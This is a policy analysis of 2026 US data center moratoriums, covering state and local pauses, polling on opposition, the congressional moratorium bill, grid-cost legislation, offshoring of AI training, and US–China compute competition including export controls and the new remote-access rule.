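Local limits had displaced little data center capacity by September 2026. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimates that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW of projects in places with restrictions faced a delay. Most of the other projects were exempt or would not need the blocked approval until the pause ended. US capacity under construction also grew 48% between December and June, according to real estate figures in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put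 US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

Aurora, Colorado, is a typical recent case. On November 23 its council paused new data center applications in much of the city. The developer Vantage dropped a 500-MW project there the same evening and did not name a replacement site. Microsoft had applied for another data center hours before the pause began, and land on the eastern side of the city stayed open, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

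After opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, a developer moved a data center across the state line to Mississippi, according to the advocacy group AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The group used the example to argue for a national moratorium, since the people who had objected would breathe the same air with the data center in either state.

Statewide freezes make such moves harder, especially in Texas. Nickelsburg's *How the blue wave affects Microsoft and Amazon’s data center ambitions* reported that the two companies had expanded from the Pacific Northwest to Ohio, Georgia and Texas in search of power and easier approvals. All three states have now elected governors who promised a pause. Miquel Vila, who leads research at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, said Texas "was supposed to be the backup option of everyone". Developers could still turn to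 Oklahoma, Florida or Alabama, where candidates who backed a moratorium lost. But they would have to find land, permits and power again, and it is too early to know how many will do so.

On-site power has also become a less reliable way to avoid the limits. Cleanview found that 56.1 GW of the planned capacity in the nine states includes on-site gas plants, with 45 GW of that in Texas. These plants still need air permits, and Barkin and colleagues reported that Texas stopped issuing them for data centers in September and Oregon in October. In New Mexico, most of OpenAI's Project Jupiter campus is under construction while the air permit for its gas plants is still pending. A developer that has already put up buildings cannot easily leave.

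### Moves abroad, and the work that has to stay

On November 4, the day after the elections, Google announced that it would invest $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028. It had already announced a related $160 million water project there on November 2, according to Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026), so the investment may not have been a response to the vote. The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028* reports that only Google's first Malaysian campus is operating and the others are still planned.

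The investment is also small compared with what American states might block. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, $15 billion would pay for about 0.4 GW, even if Google spent none of it on water, energy or training workers. In April, all of Malaysia's data centers drew less power than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can use today. Malaysia could take some American projects, but not tens of gigawatts within a few years.

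Other signs of a move abroad are weaker still. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that Anthropic told prospective investors it was looking at sites around the world to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Sunnucks's other evidence is mostly predictions by consultants and executives, some of whom work in countries that hope to attract the business. One of them, Arnold Platz, who runs a recycling firm in Hungary, expects "diversification, not an exodus".

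How much can leave depends on the work. One executive in Sunnucks' article said Anthropic and OpenAI need American data centers because distance causes delay. For an ordinary chatbot this is mostly wrong, because a signal takes only about 0.15 seconds to travel from California to Malaysia and back through optical fiber. The delay matters more in these cases:

- Live voice conversation, where people notice pauses of a few tenths of a second.
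- Agents that keep consulting data stored in the United States. An agent that makes 500 requests one after another would lose 75 seconds to distance.
- Work on data that a law or contract requires a company to keep in the country.

Training has none of these ties to customers. Its chips must be close to one another, but they can be almost anywhere with enough power. Stanislav Kazanov of the software firm Innowise also told Sunnucks that training was the work most likely to leave, though he expected companies to try friendlier states and federal land first. A state that blocks data centers to slow AI may therefore lose the chips used to train new models while keeping those used to answer its residents' questions.

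A developer that trains abroad also has to protect its model's weights from theft in a country whose government it may not trust, and it needs American permission to export the most advanced chips to many places. The US government can therefore restrict companies from moving training abroad even without the export ban in the moratorium bill, if it is willing to deny licenses to American companies.

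## Support and opposition in the United States

A government that wanted to limit data centers would need support from far more people than those who worry about the pace of AI. By late 2026, it could seek that support among Americans who did not want a data center near their homes. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed building one within three miles of where they lived rose from 28% in January to half by October. These opponents have done more than any other group to make a limit politically possible. But most of them worry about electricity bills, water, land or jobs, and a limit that satisfied them might not slow AI at all.

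### What people say they oppose

Most other polls find more opposition. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) cites a March Gallup survey, and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares the November exit polls. The table also includes an August survey from *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation) and a later one from *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* (Rasmussen Reports).

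| Poll (2026) | Who answered | Where the data center would be | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Americans | In their area | About 70% |
| The Conversation, August | 1,000 adults | In their community | 65% |
| Politico, October | Americans | Within three miles of home | 50% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Voters | In their community | 76% |
| CBS exit poll, November | Voters | In their community | 76% |
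| Rasmussen Reports, November 23 | Voters | Near them | 57% |

Exit polls reach only people who voted, and in 2026 those voters favored Democrats. This probably raised the exit-poll figure for opposition, since 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a local data center.

People can oppose a data center nearby without wanting fewer of them nationally, let alone slower AI. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Supporters of a national moratorium would have to win over people who object to a data center only when it is close.

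Polls about AI itself show broad support for regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 29, 79% of voters thought safety was more important than innovation in AI, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that most voters in a Reuters poll published in October wanted new government rules. But people can want safety tests and new rules without wanting development to slow down, so these polls are weak evidence of support for a pause.

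People mostly give local reasons for opposing data centers. Asked in the August survey to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, including water, 15% their quality of life, such as noise, and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. In an October survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, higher electricity bills were the top worry at 23%, followed by harm from AI and strain on the grid, each at 15%, and water use at 13%. The surveys differ on whether bills or the environment matter more, but in each only about one person in seven was mainly concerned about AI.

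These answers may understate how much AI matters to opponents of data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good and that these voters oppose a local data center, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Someone who distrusts AI may find it easier to complain about water. It is also possible that people who dislike a local project come to dislike the technology behind it.

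Some people fear that AI will take their jobs, and others doubt that a data center will bring many new ones. According to Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, Oracle representatives have said the company's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but The Texas Tribune reported that running it would take only about 100 people. Abilene has gained in other ways, with sales tax revenue through May 34% higher than a year earlier, though rents also rose by almost half.

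### Data centers in the November elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, by Lundry's count, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. The election site Ballotpedia counted 41 measures and 40 wins. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of farmland for a data center, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

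Supporters of data center restrictions did best in votes on specific projects, averaging 79%. They averaged 51% in votes on procedures that never mentioned data centers, such as adopting a zoning system. Their one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, was in a vote on such a procedure. According to Trish's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, a project was already under way there, and local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce tax revenue.

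Democrats who campaigned against data centers also won some of the biggest races. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, and Keisha Lance Bottoms was elected governor of Georgia after promising a statewide pause.

It is less clear how many votes the issue moved. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter called AI data centers crucial. But only 3% of the 1,952 registered voters in the TrueDot survey named data centers as the most important issue.

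TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Only 33% of that half said data centers had influenced their vote. Many people apparently say an issue influenced them unless they have an easy way to say it didn't.

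Data centers therefore seem to have mattered, but much less than corruption and the cost of living. Politicians may still treat them as politically risky. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee warned in an internal memo that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one", according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*.

### New York's pause

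In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to one year in state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 MW, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). During the pause, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation is to identify rules that could address concerns about how data centers operate.

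Data centers that already have permits can go ahead, as can those below 50 MW. Under the assumptions in the 1-GW example, a site just below that threshold could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, twice what it takes to train a recent frontier model. The threshold makes sense for protecting the grid and the neighbors, but it would not stop a developer from training.

Earlier in the year, Maine's legislature had voted to bar permits for data centers until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project with strong local support.

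### The Texas freeze

Texas matters more than New York for AI training because it would host about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott had long encouraged the industry. In 2015 he signed a law that gave large data centers a 20-year sales tax break, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

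By the summer of 2026, rural communities were opposing data centers. On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections to the state's grid and ordered an audit of the power, water, tax breaks and neighborhood effects of every project seeking a connection, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*. The queue of large projects stood at 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, though the state's chief utility regulator had said that much of it would never materialize.

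The halt applied to large data centers, meaning sites that need at least 75 MW if Abbott used the same threshold as SB 6, the Texas law on large electricity customers. Critics complained that the halt missed most of the state's mid-size projects and had no clear timeline or means of enforcement, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Developers could also still seek permits for gas plants that would power their sites without the grid.

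On September 21, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data center projects until the state water board and the grid operator, ERCOT, had finished their reviews. The commission issues air permits for power plants and stormwater permits for construction.

Enforcement was poor. Only days later, TCEQ sent out preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to power data centers, according to a report by the advocacy groups FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary said the agency had approved no permits. In October the groups found that TCEQ's automated filing system was still approving some construction permits. The agency then suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper.

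Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would lift the freeze right after the election. On November 13, ten days after Abbott lost, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information. TCEQ was issuing permits again by November 16, eight weeks after the order. ERCOT had received answers from 433 of 465 projects but did not plan to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first approvals went to a 750-MW gas plant for SpaceX's proposed data center at Starbase, on the Gulf Coast.

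Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She has promised a moratorium on "any new permits" until the legislature passes laws that would do the following:

- end subsidies for data centers
- make developers show that households will not pay more for power or water
- require licensed union labor and ban nondisclosure agreements
- give communities a say in where data centers go

She can order the moratorium largely on her own authority, but she needs the legislature for the rest. Republicans still control the state Senate, though they may agree to some of her plan. Mesa reports that 23 senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, support repealing the tax break.

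The moratorium might have little effect on AI training for several years. According to Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, Modo Energy counts about 25 GW of data centers under construction in Texas, another 4.6 GW with permits and 90 GW at earlier stages. A ban on new permits would leave almost 30 GW free to proceed. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy thinks that if the moratorium affects only projects without permits, developers should worry more about getting enough chips than about the moratorium.

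The moratorium could also be short, perhaps four to eight months, because the legislative session ends in May and most new laws would take effect on September 1. Hinojosa told CNN that she does not hate data centers but hates "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". This suggests she wants to change the terms on which companies build and then let them build.

### How much local moratoriums delay

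Cities and counties have acted more often than states. Brookings counted at least 100 localities with moratoriums by late July, and at least 15 states that had considered one. Truthout reports more than 500 jurisdictions before the elections, but that figure includes permanent bans.

A count of places is a poor measure of capacity, because many towns that ban data centers were never going to get one. Estimates of capacity range from 1.5 GW, which Barkin and colleagues found delayed in September, to 158.6 GW, which Cleanview counts as planned in states with a promised or actual pause. In Texas alone, a pause could affect roughly the 90 GW that Modo Energy counts as early-stage projects, though that figure also includes sites that companies have only announced.

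### The moratorium bill in Congress

When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their moratorium plan in March, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's House version had nine Democratic cosponsors when she introduced it in June (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). That week Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium. His support matters more than most because his committee oversees energy and he may soon chair it.

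At an event hosted by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch on November 17, a group of House Democrats asked Congress to pass the bill. The speakers included Jim McGovern, Chellie Pingree and two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy and Will Lawrence, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what bills the House votes on. Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department.

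From January, Democrats will have a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The moratorium's sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and it would then have to pass three votes.

1. In the House, 218 votes are enough if every member is present. Democrats could lose about 40 of their own members and still pass the bill, but far fewer than 218 have endorsed it.
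2. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Even if all 56 Democrats agreed, they would need four Republicans.
3. President Trump would almost certainly veto the bill. To override him, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators on top of every Democrat.

Supporters could instead attach a limit to a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as a government funding bill. Trump would then have to accept the limit or veto the whole bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested this route for AI rules in general and told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. But party leaders would have to be willing to risk a government shutdown over a moratorium. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has named protecting consumers from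 higher energy costs as a priority, which is a much smaller demand than a moratorium.

Democrats will have more power to investigate. Committee chairs can demand records of accidents and make AI executives testify, and Trump cannot veto a hearing. Hearings could draw attention to the dangers of AI instead of the cost of electricity, but they would not slow construction.

### Making data centers pay for the grid

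The main alternative to a moratorium is to let companies build data centers as long as other electricity customers do not pay for them. In March, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI made a legally nonbinding pledge to Trump to build or buy new power for their data centers and pay for grid upgrades.

On September 16, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3. The bill would require states to consider making data centers of at least 100 MW pay the added cost of the infrastructure that serves them, but states could decide against it. Schumer called the bill a "fraud", and Senate Democrats blocked it in a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Senate has still not passed it.

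A stronger rule became law on December 3, when Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It bars utilities from shifting the added retail costs of serving data centers to other customers (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). New data centers must have a plan to pay for the extra demand or build their own power supply.

These provisions are a small part of a 500-page law whose main purpose is to speed up construction. It shortens environmental reviews, restricts who can sue over a project and makes it harder for courts to stop one. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reported that some communities may have fewer ways to block projects they oppose. New power plants and transmission lines would also help data centers get electricity sooner, so the law probably allows AI companies to grow faster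 even as it responds to the complaint about electricity bills.

The House passed the law by 249 to 176. Most Democrats voted against it, but 46 in the House and 15 senators who caucus with the party supported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*. Some opponents wanted to wait until January, when Democrats could negotiate a better deal.

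Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, has a bill that would give a federal regulator sole authority over what many utilities charge data centers above 50 MW, with fines of up to $10 million a day. He also plans a broader "mega data center bill" that would cover electricity, water, farmland and secrecy agreements. Landsman says there "has to be a slowing down" until Congress has settled what protections residents should get, but his approach would let construction continue after that.

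### Unions, industry and national security

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argue that Congress has fallen behind a technology that could threaten jobs, privacy and human survival, and that a moratorium would give lawmakers time to catch up. Environmental groups do much of the organizing for the bill. In June, hundreds of groups, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth, signed a letter asking Congress for a moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *Corporate Tax Dodgers' Lobbying and Political Spending Records Reveal 'Self-Reinforcing Loop'*. They cited lost jobs, economic concentration and damage to communities and the environment.

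Labor unions are harder to win over. They supported the permitting law, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, and construction workers would lose work if data center construction stopped. The moratorium's sponsors and Hinojosa both try to address this by demanding union labor on future projects. Unions might support a short pause if it led to better contracts, but this offer gives them little reason to support a long one.

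The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says a moratorium would slow essential online services, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and cost local governments billions of dollars in taxes. Its argument about services is stronger against broad limits than against a limit on only the largest AI sites, because hospitals, banks and schools also use data centers. Evidence from Abilene gives some support to its claim about tax revenue, although state tax breaks reduce the benefit.

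Critics who cite national security come from both parties. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a national moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* (Bennett, 2026) reports that Fetterman said "China wins" when New York announced its pause, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the pause "backwards". The argument that restrictions help China is much harder to answer for a national moratorium than for a county that refuses a single site. Democrats who are uneasy about a moratorium can also use it as a respectable reason to vote no.

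Brookings objects for a different reason: officials have to use the time a pause gives them to collect data, negotiate with companies and write rules, or the same fight will resume when the pause ends. The Texas permit freeze, for example, ended early, before ERCOT had published its audit.

### A dispute among people who worry about AI safety

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe might seem natural supporters of a moratorium, but they disagree about it.

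Some critics think a pause on data center construction would achieve too little. Existing data centers would keep running, so a year without construction might delay frontier AI by only a few months, which fits the earlier calculations for a freeze on new permits. Critics also doubt that anyone would use those months well, since Congress has no plan to use them for safety research. Developers behind the frontier could catch up in the meantime, including some who release models anyone can download.

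Critics also object that the moratorium could discredit AI safety politically. Many voters associate the moratorium with complaints about water and pollution, some of which AI-safety advocates consider exaggerated. If Congress came to see AI safety as left-wing environmentalism, Republicans might oppose later proposals to regulate training, even ones more likely to prevent a catastrophe. These critics would rather use their political influence to push for safety tests, monitoring of compute and an international treaty.

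Supporters can answer that the public is angry whether or not safety advocates join in. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says data centers stand for both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their livelihoods to AI. On this view, advocates can turn a fight over a data center into a discussion about AI. The groups behind the moratorium have begun to combine the two issues, and the Common Dreams article calls for a ban on superintelligence as well as a halt to construction.

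Even a bill that fails could make a pause in AI development seem less extreme, and some critics of the moratorium accept this. Polls show that opposition to data centers crosses party lines, so the issue does not have to become a left-wing one. But the national bill's sponsors are almost all progressives, and few opponents of local data centers give the dangers of AI as their main reason. Advocates of regulating training would still have to persuade most of those opponents.

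### What would remain if data centers paid their costs

The August survey allows a rough estimate of how much opposition might shrink if companies dealt with people's complaints. This assumes that each opponent has only one reason and would drop their opposition once it was resolved. If data centers stopped raising utility costs, opposition would fall from 65% to 55%. If they also stopped harming the environment, it would fall to 27%. Resolving complaints about noise and quality of life as well would leave about 12%, close to the share who distrust AI and the industry.

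This test probably exaggerates the decline, because many people have several reasons and might not believe a company that claimed to have solved the problem. But bills were a more common worry in the TrueDot survey, so lower bills might win over more people than the August figures suggest. Some opponents also want a say in the decision. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves.

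Legislators would probably stop opposing data centers sooner than local residents would. Nearly the whole House voted for the weak bill on grid costs, while the moratorium began with nine cosponsors. Many politicians who attack data centers are asking for lower electricity bills and better terms, and they could claim success once they got them. Residents could keep fighting individual projects through zoning and lawsuits, but AI companies can get around scattered local refusals more easily than a national limit.

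If the Texas legislature protects households from higher bills in 2027 and Hinojosa then lifts her moratorium, polls taken before and after would show how much of the opposition to data centers was about money. Another accident like the Hugging Face attack, or a wave of layoffs blamed on AI, could change the result by giving voters a reason for opposition that companies could not remove by paying for power lines.

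## Competition between the United States and China

Congress could stop data center construction across the United States, but not in China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

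The objection is serious. If Chinese developers kept going, an American limit would delay dangerous AI only until China caught up, and the most capable systems would then belong to an authoritarian rival. China's lead might also be permanent, because once AI does most AI research, the country with the best models can improve them fastest, and even a short lead might keep growing. And a construction freeze would be hard to reverse in time, because large data centers take years to build. If Congress discovered in 2028 that China had caught up, the data centers it then allowed might not be ready until 2030 or later.

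How much this matters depends on whether China has enough chips and electricity to take the lead, and whether its developers can keep advancing without learning from American models.

### Who has the chips and who has the power

Most of the world's AI compute is American. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data and China 15%. The data covered only a small part of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese companies had good reason not to disclose theirs. But ownership figures also indicate an American lead. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so China owned at most 29%.

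The difference between the two countries is mainly in chips. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Bessent was defending the administration's policy and gave no evidence for this estimate. Chinese AI companies rent NVIDIA's chips in Malaysia, which is better evidence because they would have little reason to do so if they could get enough good chips at home.

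The positions are reversed for electricity. China has been adding several times as much generating capacity each year as the United States, although much of it is wind and solar power, which on average produces far less than its rated maximum. A limit on power or construction would therefore worsen an existing shortage in the United States but leave China's main shortage unchanged.

Spare electricity can make up for less efficient chips only if a developer can get enough of those chips. A developer using NVIDIA's older H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each, would need about 1.25 GW to match the speed of the 1-GW example site. China could probably supply the extra 250 MW without much trouble, but the developer would also need about 730,000 H100s, which the export controls make hard to get.

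### How far behind Chinese developers are

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI capability by about four to eight months. The lead looks smaller by other measures. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7%. Qi also quotes an analysis by the bank JPMorgan, which found that two Chinese models released over the summer, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the best American models. Both are free to download and much cheaper to run.

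These findings conflict less than they seem to. A difference in test scores doesn't translate into a fixed number of months, because models that can already answer most of a test's questions gain few points from further progress. The scores also compare released models. Companies sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so American companies' internal lead can be several months longer than their public one.

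The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. That is longer than the current lead of four to eight months because Chinese developers would have less to copy. They would be progressing at between a third and two-thirds of the frontier's previous pace. The group did not calculate the one-year figure from data, so its accuracy depends on the group's judgment about how much China copies.

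### Distillation and original Chinese research

One form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs far less than finding out how to produce such answers in the first place. But each round improves the developer's model less as it approaches the stronger model's level, and going much further requires other methods. Chinese developers also use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they may steal some that American companies keep secret.

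If Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States could slow both by slowing itself. The newsletter writer mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that this might be nearly as effective as a treaty and much faster. The United States might also keep its lead, because American companies could delay releasing new models while still working on them internally, which would leave foreign developers with nothing new to distill. However, this delay would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities more than it would slow research.

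The evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models is thin, as mtslive admits. Much of it consists of social media posts, including a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of what explains Kimi K3's abilities. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, but they have a commercial interest in a crackdown. mtslive would like someone to measure how much of each foreign release comes from American models. Only foreign developers have all the training data needed to measure this well, and they have little reason to share it.

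There is also good evidence that Chinese developers can do original work. DeepSeek, for example, published two methods in 2024 that other developers have since used. One, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about text it has already processed, which reduces the memory needed for long texts. The other, group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to the same question and learns from how each one scores against the others, so the developer doesn't have to train a second model to predict the scores. According to mtslive, American companies have made several Chinese techniques central to the design of their own models.

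Even strong evidence of copying would not show how well Chinese developers would do without it. Companies copy when doing so takes fewer resources than other ways to improve. If American progress stopped, Chinese developers could move staff and chips from distillation to original research, and they might advance faster than their current reliance on copying suggests. They would still have far fewer chips for experiments than American developers.

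### How long the lead would last

The pace of independent Chinese research matters more than the exact size of the lead. Suppose the lead is six months. On the earlier calculation, in which algorithms improve threefold a year, two years with frozen compute would give American developers about 6.5 months of progress at the old pace. They would therefore be moving at 27% of their old speed. The time China needs to draw level is then

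lead ÷ (China's pace − American pace)

with both paces measured against the frontier's speed before the freeze.

| China's pace, relative to the old frontier | Months to draw level if US developers halt | Months to draw level if US compute freezes but research continues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 26 |
| 75% | 8 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 6 | 8 |

The AI Futures Project's estimate implies roughly the pace in the top row. At that pace, the United States would still be slightly ahead after a two-year freeze. If Chinese developers could advance on their own as fast as the frontier did before the freeze, they would catch up in eight months.

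A freeze on new permits would leave the United States more time than the table shows, because it would take effect late. The calculation also assumes that both paces stay constant, which might not hold if one side became much better at using AI for research.

The AI Futures Project concludes that the United States could reasonably slow down for up to about a year without an agreement. If China looked likely to take the lead, American companies could speed up again. That would be more realistic under a rule on how companies use their compute than under a construction freeze, because a company can reassign its chips quickly but cannot quickly make up a year of lost construction. A government that wanted to slow down alone and keep the option of racing later should therefore prefer restricting how companies use their chips to restricting construction.

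Gan's model takes its 75% risk from the group's worked example, in which careful regulation lowers that risk to around 40% while the United States stays ahead. Even 40% would be an extraordinary risk to accept. The group expects an international agreement to provide years, and perhaps decades, of extra time.

The risk of theft weakens the case for racing. The AI Futures Project warns that American AI companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a powerful model soon after an American company finished it. The company would then have taken the risks of going fast without gaining much of a lead. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when its lead mattered.

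The group also thinks China might slow down voluntarily, because its leaders don't want to lose control of AI either. The group does not say how likely that is.

### Export controls as a limit on a rival

The United States already limits China's compute by restricting chip exports. The history of these controls gives some idea of how well an infrastructure limit holds when the target country wants to evade it.

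The controls have changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licenses to export NVIDIA's H200 chip to China case by case. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and requires exporters to show that these sales won't take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.

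For every million H200s that American customers received, China could get up to 500,000. Those chips would draw about 0.85 GW and have roughly 70% of the peak speed of the 1-GW example site. Chinese buyers have shown little interest so far. Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to develop its own chips.

Chinese companies have also got around the controls. According to an American indictment reported in Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), people used hairdryers to remove serial-number labels from servers with NVIDIA chips and put the labels on dummy machines, while the real servers went to China. Officials suspect the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, which runs data centers in Malaysia, of diverting chips. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of NVIDIA chips in two years and denies the allegation, according to The Tech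 Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

Renting chips was easier and apparently legal. The controls covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could pay to use one in another country. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Computing had also moved abroad after China banned Bitcoin mining, but this time the customers stayed in China.

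It is hard to say how much the export controls have slowed Chinese AI. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones with a small fraction of the compute, which suggests that a country short of chips can stay close to the frontier while it can learn from the leader. But they might have caught up by now if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

### The rule on remote access

A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), aimed at the rental of American chips, took effect on November 19, 2026. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use the chips to "train advanced SI models" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

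A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center also needs authorization if it starts using chips it already has to serve such customers above the threshold. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, to get a license.

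The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for 16,000. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s or H200s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. A data center with that many chips needs a little over 1 MW. At a third of their peak speed, the chips would take more than six years to train a recent frontier model.

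The rule adds up capacity across data centers that share work over a network. A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places, but a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, so their capacity would be counted together. Scattered chips would remain useful for serving customers, running small experiments and generating training data. The rule therefore separates large training runs from other work better than a power limit would, though not perfectly. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

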